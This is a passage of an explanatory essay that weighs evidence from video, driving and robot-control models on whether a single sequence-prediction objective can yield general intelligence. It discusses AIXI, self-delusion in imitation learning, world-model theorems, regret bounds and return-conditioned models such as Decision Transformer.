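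To test whether the policies anticipate what will happen, Yang and colleagues used a simple linear model to predict an object's future position from each policy's internal state. On a block-stacking task, the average error was 9.5 pixels for AdaPolicy and 15.8 for the ordinary policy. So AdaPolicy's state contains information about the future, although no training loss directly targeted it. The test is weaker evidence that the policy can predict events the robot doesn't cause, because a policy can anticipate where it will put a block by anticipating its own movements.

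AdaPolicy is weaker evidence against large-scale video pretraining, because LingBot-VA scored about seven points higher than it on RoboTwin with the same number of demonstrations per task. But AdaPolicy needed only about 60 hours of processing on a single graphics card for those 50 tasks, using a vision model that others had already trained.

### What video adds and what robot data must supply

Video prediction seems most useful for reducing the number of demonstrations a robot needs. With 25 demonstrations of making breakfast, LingBot-VA completed 81.7% of the steps, while π0.5 completed 73.0% with 50. The models also differ in their earlier training, so video prediction may not explain the whole gap.

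It is less clear whether the robot needs to predict video while it is working. When Li and colleagues removed that step from LingBot-VA and kept video only as an extra training signal, success on RoboTwin fell from 92.9% to 48.3%. But the Fast-WAM paper concludes that modelling video helps mainly during training, and Fast-WAM scored 91.9% and 91.8% on the same benchmark. LingBot-VA's success rate may therefore have fallen because its own action network depends on predicted images, not because robots generally need them. The images can also be rough, since cutting LingBot-VA's denoising steps from 25 to 15 did not change its success rate.

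A video model can get much better at predicting video and still have almost as much to learn from actions. In one experiment in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), extra training on videos of the target tasks cut the video model's prediction loss to about a thirty-fourth of its previous value, but the action network's loss still required changes to the video model that were 96% as large as before.

Robot data therefore has to link visible changes to the commands for a particular machine. Even after mid-training Cosmos 3 on 61,300 hours of actions, NVIDIA had to give it new action layers and train them on Droid, because that robot's controller expects joint positions. Ordinary video also lacks some information, such as how hard a gripper is pressing. Li and colleagues suggest adding touch and force sensors.

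VPP2 trained on demonstrations from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, and succeeded 32.3% of the time overall, compared with 22.5% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra and 6.9% for π0.5. VPP2 did much better than GPT-6 Astra on tasks that require precision (35.2% versus 4.0%), but much worse when the instructions called for familiar skills in new contexts (4.1% versus 31.0%).

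Guo and colleagues combined the two kinds of ability by having a vision-language model choose each next step and VPP2 carry it out, after training VPP2 on demonstrations divided into such steps. Average success on five groups of RoboDojo tasks rose from 27.6% to 57.6%, and in tic-tac-toe it rose from 0% to 38%.

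## From success in these domains to general intelligence

The claim that one sequence-prediction objective, scaled up, is enough for general intelligence goes well beyond video, driving and robots. Nobody can test it directly yet, so its defenders have to argue from the successes so far. The argument needs four premises:

1. Systems that generate video, drive cars and control robots all train on the same objective, which is to predict recorded sequences.
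2. This objective explains why they work.
3. The three domains are varied enough to stand for intelligence in general.
4. Whatever these systems still lack, they can learn from the same objective.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a well-known advocate of next-token prediction, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that the approach would go very far but was probably not the exact form that general intelligence would take.

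### One objective or several

Emu3.5 predicts codes for pictures, MotionLM predicts half-second movements in traffic, and π0 predicts a second of joint positions. All three are trained in a similar way, by bringing their output closer to recorded data.

But the losses differ, and Cosmos 3 combines two of them in one model. Several of the best systems also learned from rewards. Waymo's cars and π\*0.6 trained on both rewards and recordings, and Gigaflow learned to drive without any recordings of people.

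A defender can reply that next-token prediction, denoising and latent prediction are variations on one idea, and that rewards only refine what a model has learned through prediction. This reply covers most of the cases, but not Gigaflow. However, if "prediction" includes all three methods, the successes support only a claim about prediction in that broad sense. If engineers combine several losses differently for each job, their success can't show that any one of the losses is enough.

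### What explains the success

Sutskever defends the second premise by arguing that a good enough next-token predictor has to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's words depend on their thoughts, feelings and habits, so a model that predicts the words well must somehow represent these too. The same reasoning applies to the video models that learned how a lamp swings. To predict how a new lamp would move, they had to represent something equivalent to its length.

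Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, objects in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that training will favour any easier rule that predicts equally well. His example is a transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the position of the pieces from its internal features, which suggested it had learned a model of the board. But it had also learned rules such as "if B4 does not come before A4 in the list, B4 is empty", which don't hold in every game.

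Spiegel argues that even in the best case, Othello is a poor guide to the physical world, because no text describes a kitchen as completely as a list of moves determines an Othello board. Spiegel conjectures that with enough text, a language model could learn which nouns can follow "the apple is in" and never write that a fridge is inside an apple, without representing the size of either.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to models that train on video and actions, because they learn from more than text. The part about easy rules still applies, since driving models learned to repeat the driver's last action, and robot models with finely sampled actions learned to repeat the last token. A defender can answer that a larger model will eventually abandon a shortcut, because every case where the shortcut fails adds to the loss. That answer holds only if the recordings contain enough such cases,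 so the choice of data explains part of the success.

In a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, *Learning and Control*, Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, raised the related question of why language models had succeeded where video models had failed. *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (latentnumber, 2025), a reader's discussion of the essay, quotes Levine's statement of the tempting inference that if a simple, elegant algorithm reproduces essential functions of the human mind, it is probably the right model of how the mind works. In the same way, scientists accept Hooke's law for springs because it is simple and predicts well.

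The difference between text and video is a reason to doubt this inference. According to notes on the essay in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, people produce most text, while cameras produce video. A language model can therefore copy how people already represent a problem, but a video model has to find useful representations by itself.

If that is right, the objective alone can't explain the success of language models, because much the same objective achieved less with video. This is a good argument, but the comparison isn't controlled, because video also takes far more tokens than text and is more repetitive. Toto's slower improvement with scale may be due to these differences. Levine's explanation leaves open whether prediction would be enough with the right data, such as robot demonstrations, which contain human decisions as well as pictures.

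### How much the three domains represent

Video, driving and robot control pose different problems. A video can show almost any scene, driving involves other people who react, and a robot has to move objects without breaking them. A method that makes progress in all three probably isn't specific to one kind of data.

But these domains also share features that make prediction easier. People or cameras have already recorded many good examples, the tasks are mostly short, and a person sets the goal. General intelligence would also include discovering things that nobody has recorded.

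In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, both leading researchers in reinforcement learning, base their case for learning from reward on this difference. They accept that imitating people can produce competent systems with a very wide range of skills. But they argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the data.

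Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then used reinforcement learning with a formal proving system to generate another 100 million.

Silver and Sutton also imagine an agent that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago, and so might explain a physical problem by the spirits in things. An agent trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Scientists got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, so Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent also has to test its ideas against the world. Its rewards should come from measured results, such as exam marks or the strength of a new material, because a human judge may not recognise a better idea before seeing it work. Silver argued similarly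 in a Heidelberg talk, reported by Physics World, that giving a machine what people already know doesn't show how it could learn to solve problems for itself.

Sutskever replied to a version of this objection in 2023. He argued that a model that understands people well enough could extrapolate from ordinary people to predict what someone with much greater insight would do, even if no such person exists.

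By November 2025, Sutskever was more doubtful about how well models extrapolate. Speaking to Patel again in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

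Spiegel doubts the third premise for another reason. He thinks a general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, and that joining separate models of text, images and actions can't produce one. Each model has its own encoder, decoder and training, so nothing ensures that they all represent a concept the same way. He would prefer one system for all perception and another for all action. But his objection is mainly to architecture, and PsiBorg already handles images, depth and actions with a single transformer, though its reliability is still unknown.

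### What perfect prediction leaves out

The fourth premise is hard to refute by experiment, because someone can always expect a larger model to learn what the current one lacks. A theoretical approach is to assume perfect prediction and ask what an agent would still need.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an ideal agent called AIXI, which predicts using a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs count more. No computer can run this method in full, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents it as a universal solution to passive prediction, in which the predictor observes but does not act.

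To choose actions, Hutter adds a reward and a rule for planning. If h is the history so far, a an action, o the next observation and r the next reward, the value of a situation is

V(h) = max over a of the average of [ r + V(h, a, o, r) ]

For each action, the agent adds up the rewards it can expect until a fixed end point, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. The predictor supplies the probabilities used to calculate these expected rewards.

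Suppose only one step is left and two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. If the shorter program is correct, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. If the longer program is correct, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 10. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button. If the longer program's reward were 2 instead of 10, the right button's expected reward would be only 0.4, and AIXI would press the left one. The programs' probabilities are the same in both cases, so knowing which program is more likely to be correct isn't enough to choose a button.

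AIXI learns entirely by prediction, including the prediction of rewards, and its planning rule never learns anything. V-JEPA 2-AC is similar, with a learned predictor and a fixed search program. A defender of prediction can fairly cite these designs, but the fourth premise then needs an exception for goals and planning. AIXI also learns from the results of its own actions, which a fixed set of recordings can't supply.

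Later versions of the theory keep the parts beyond sequence prediction. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists Solomonoff's induction and Bellman's decision theory among the essential ingredients. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a practical approximation of AIXI that adds actions, rewards and a tree search to a sequence predictor. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also predict their own actions, which helps them cooperate with similar agents, but they are still reinforcement learners.

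Sutskever isn't sure whether a predictor could acquire its own sense of what is worth doing. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, such as the one in RECAP. He thinks pretraining might provide something similar, but that this isn't obvious.

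### When a predictor treats its own choices as evidence

A model that predicts an expert's actions can also go wrong when it carries out its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert in the recordings knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every box opened in the recordings contains the prize.

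A model with no information about where the prize is will choose a box at random. It then treats its choice as if the expert had made it and predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The two ways of updating differ by one factor. If θ is the hidden fact that the expert knows, the probabilities after an action a and an observation o are

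P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The first is correct when the model watches an expert, whose choice of action reveals something about θ, and the second is correct when the model chose the action itself without knowing θ. The notation do(a) marks an action of the second kind, for which the factor P(a | θ) is dropped.

A slot machine with five arms shows how serious the error can be. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm, but the best arm is only a third as likely as another arm to pay nothing. If the model counts the pull as an expert's, the odds that arm 3 is the best arm rather than any given other arm double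 (6 × 1/3 = 2), so the model favors arm 3 more after losing on it.

The table shows the probability that arm 3 is the best after a run of losing pulls on it.

| Losing pulls in a row | Model treats its pulls as evidence | Model learns only from the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each method. In one run with the faulty method, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In another, it settled on arm 2. With the correct method, the model was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of each run.

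More demonstrations don't solve the problem, because each expert's pull in the recordings was evidence of what the expert knew. A larger model would only reproduce that relationship more exactly. But the problem disappears if the model can observe all the information the expert used, and shrinks if it can observe most of it. A robot that has a clear view of a T-shirt and an instruction to fold it may have nearly all the information the expert had.

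The proposed remedy is to train the model, much as DAgger does, on what the expert would have done in the situations the model's own actions led to. Learning the same thing from recordings alone, without assumptions about the hidden facts, was an open problem when the paper appeared.

### What a general agent must know

A theorem about general agents is more favourable to prediction. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. Each goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, and the agent's chance of achieving it must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

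The proof extracts the knowledge from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. Before pushing ten times, the robot must commit to one of two goals, either at most k openings or more than k. At k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a good agent commits to more than six. At k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it commits to at most seven. This switch shows that the door opens about 70% of the time, without the agent being asked for a prediction.

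If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. With n = 10,001, it is within 0.7 points. An agent that can achieve longer sequences of goals therefore has to know its environment more precisely. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the estimate from the agent with n = 101 could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a competent agent knows about rare accidents.

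Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Their proof assumes that the agent observes everything and that its policy isn't random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the guarantee for random policies is weaker and requires δ to be below one half.

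The theorem shows that a general agent has a world model, but not that anything with a world model is a general agent. Richens and colleagues describe planning as requiring both a model and a goal. A perfect model of a city's traffic doesn't include a goal, such as reaching the station. They use "world model" for the probabilities of what follows each action, while *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that other researchers use the term for video generators and several other things.

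The theorem applies to every sufficiently general agent, however it was trained, including one that learned only from rewards. It therefore supports Sutskever's idea that competence requires knowledge of the underlying reality, but it also implies that an agent can get this knowledge without a prediction loss.

### Playing against an opponent

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a next-token predictor can guide good decisions when an opponent is trying to make it fail. In each round, the model predicts the opponent's move and a separate rule chooses a response. The paper measures regret, which is how far the player's average score per round falls below what it would have been if the player had repeated the single best action, chosen in hindsight.

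If the model has perfectly learned the distribution that the opponent's moves come from, always choosing the best response gives an expected regret of at most zero. Against a hostile opponent, the same rule can fail badly. Suppose the player has to guess whether the next move is 0 or 1, and the model always gives 1 a probability of one third, so the player always guesses 0. An opponent who always plays 1 wins every round, although the player would have won every round by always guessing 1.

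Mohri and colleagues add a small amount of randomness to the response and a safeguard to the model. When the regret becomes too high, the model switches to predicting from the frequencies in the game so far. After nine 1s in a row, for example, it gives another 1 a probability of 10/11. They prove that, for any original model with an unlimited context, the regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, and that the safeguard hardly changes the distribution of sequences the model produces.

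A limited context can make it impossible to repair a model so that it has low regret without changing it substantially. For example, if a model's context covers only half the game, it can be constructed so that any repaired version with the same context length either differs substantially from the original or has a regret above 1/24 per round against some opponent. A longer context solves the problem. In experiments with small transformers trained on sequences of 1,024 bits, the repaired model had low regret on all eight tests without getting worse on its original data.

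Mohri and colleagues show that accurate prediction is compatible with robust decisions. But the response rule and the payoffs come from outside the predictor, as in AIXI, and the player learns what every possible action would have earned. Regret compares actions against the same sequence of opponent moves, so it doesn't account for how a different action might have influenced those moves. In traffic, that influence is the main difficulty.

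### Asking for a high score

The most promising defence of the fourth premise is to put the reward into the sequence. Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and others introduced in 2021, trains on recordings in which every step includes the return, the total reward from that point on. The model learns to predict the action from the situation and the return. To control an agent, a user enters a high return and the model predicts the action that goes with it. By Bayes' rule,

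P(action | situation, return) ∝ P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action)

The first factor is ordinary imitation. The second favours actions that often led to the requested return.

Asking a sequence model for a particular outcome works well if each action has a reliable result. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded drivers chose a road that always takes 20 minutes, and the other ten chose one that always takes 10. A model that only imitates them takes the faster road 10% of the time. A model asked for a 10-minute trip takes it every time, because only trips on that road were that short in the recordings. It does better than the average driver, even though it was trained only to predict.

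Asking a sequence model for a high score can produce bad decisions when scores depend partly on luck. Suppose 1,000 recordings show drivers behind a slow lorry. In 900 of them, the driver waits and scores 8. In the other 100, the driver overtakes on a blind bend; 99 score 10 and one crashes, scoring −1,000. Overtaking averages (99 × 10 − 1,000) ÷ 100 = −0.1, so waiting is far better. But every drive that scored 10 involved overtaking, so a model trained on these recordings and asked for a score of 10 always overtakes.

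Ortega and colleagues trace this to the same error as in the prize-or-frog problem. In the recordings, a score of 10 is evidence that the road around the bend was empty. When a user enters a 10, it is only the score they want, but the model's calculation still treats it as evidence that the road is empty.

One solution is to label an action by its expected result instead of the result that followed. Overtaking then gets a value of −0.1 and a negative label. The advantage labels in π\*0.6 come closer to this, because they rely partly on a value function that averages over many attempts. But the average is unreliable with too little data. If overtaking causes a crash 1% of the time, a set of 100 recordings has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no crash, in which case even the average score favours overtaking.

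Missing data causes a different failure when the best behaviour combines parts of several recordings. Suppose one driver takes 5 minutes from home to a bridge and 20 more to a depot, while another takes 20 minutes to the bridge and 5 more to the depot. Combining the two fast halves would give a 10-minute trip, but both recorded trips last 25 minutes, so a model asked for a 10-minute trip has no example to follow. If it is asked for a 25-minute trip instead and reaches the bridge in 5 minutes, it still has 20 left and takes the slow road.

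A planner can solve this by calculating the best time from each point. The depot is 5 minutes from the bridge and the bridge is 5 minutes from home, so the best trip takes 10 minutes. This is the calculation behind AIXI's formula. A large sequence model might learn to combine trips this way if it has trained on many similar maps, but the prediction loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

Sutskever's question about a person of exceptional insight also calls for a result better than any in the recordings. The model may well find the answer if it requires combining things people already know. But if the answer depends on a fact nobody has discovered, someone has to run an experiment, and Silver and Sutton's objection is strongest in that case.

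### When everything counts as prediction

If rewards, corrections and the results of practice are all put into a sequence, almost any training method can count as sequence prediction. For example, someone could record Gigaflow's policy driving for a billion kilometres and train a next-token model on the log. The new model might drive just as well with cross-entropy as its only loss, but it would be copying behaviour that Gigaflow's policy had learned from a reward.

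If this counts as success for sequence prediction, the fourth premise is true of every skill that any method can discover. The premise would then be useless, because no result could count against it and it would not help anyone decide how to train the next system.

Supporters of reward can argue the same way. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis that a single reward, maximised well enough in a complex environment, could produce broad intelligence. A programmer can define the reward as the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the recorded token. This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so ordinary next-token training maximises this reward. Every language model trained this way then counts as evidence that reward is enough. If the same model can be cited as evidence both that prediction is enough and that reward is enough, neither claim explains why the model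 works.

The claim is meaningful only if its defenders specify in advance what the sequence may contain and whose actions produce it. If they allow only recordings of other people, without scores, the kart that kept falling off its track even after training on extra laps of human driving is evidence against them. If they also allow scores but no new attempts, they have to show that a model can get past the blind bend and find the 10-minute trip. If they allow unlimited practice with scores, they agree with Silver and Sutton about where the training signal comes from and disagree only about which loss to use.
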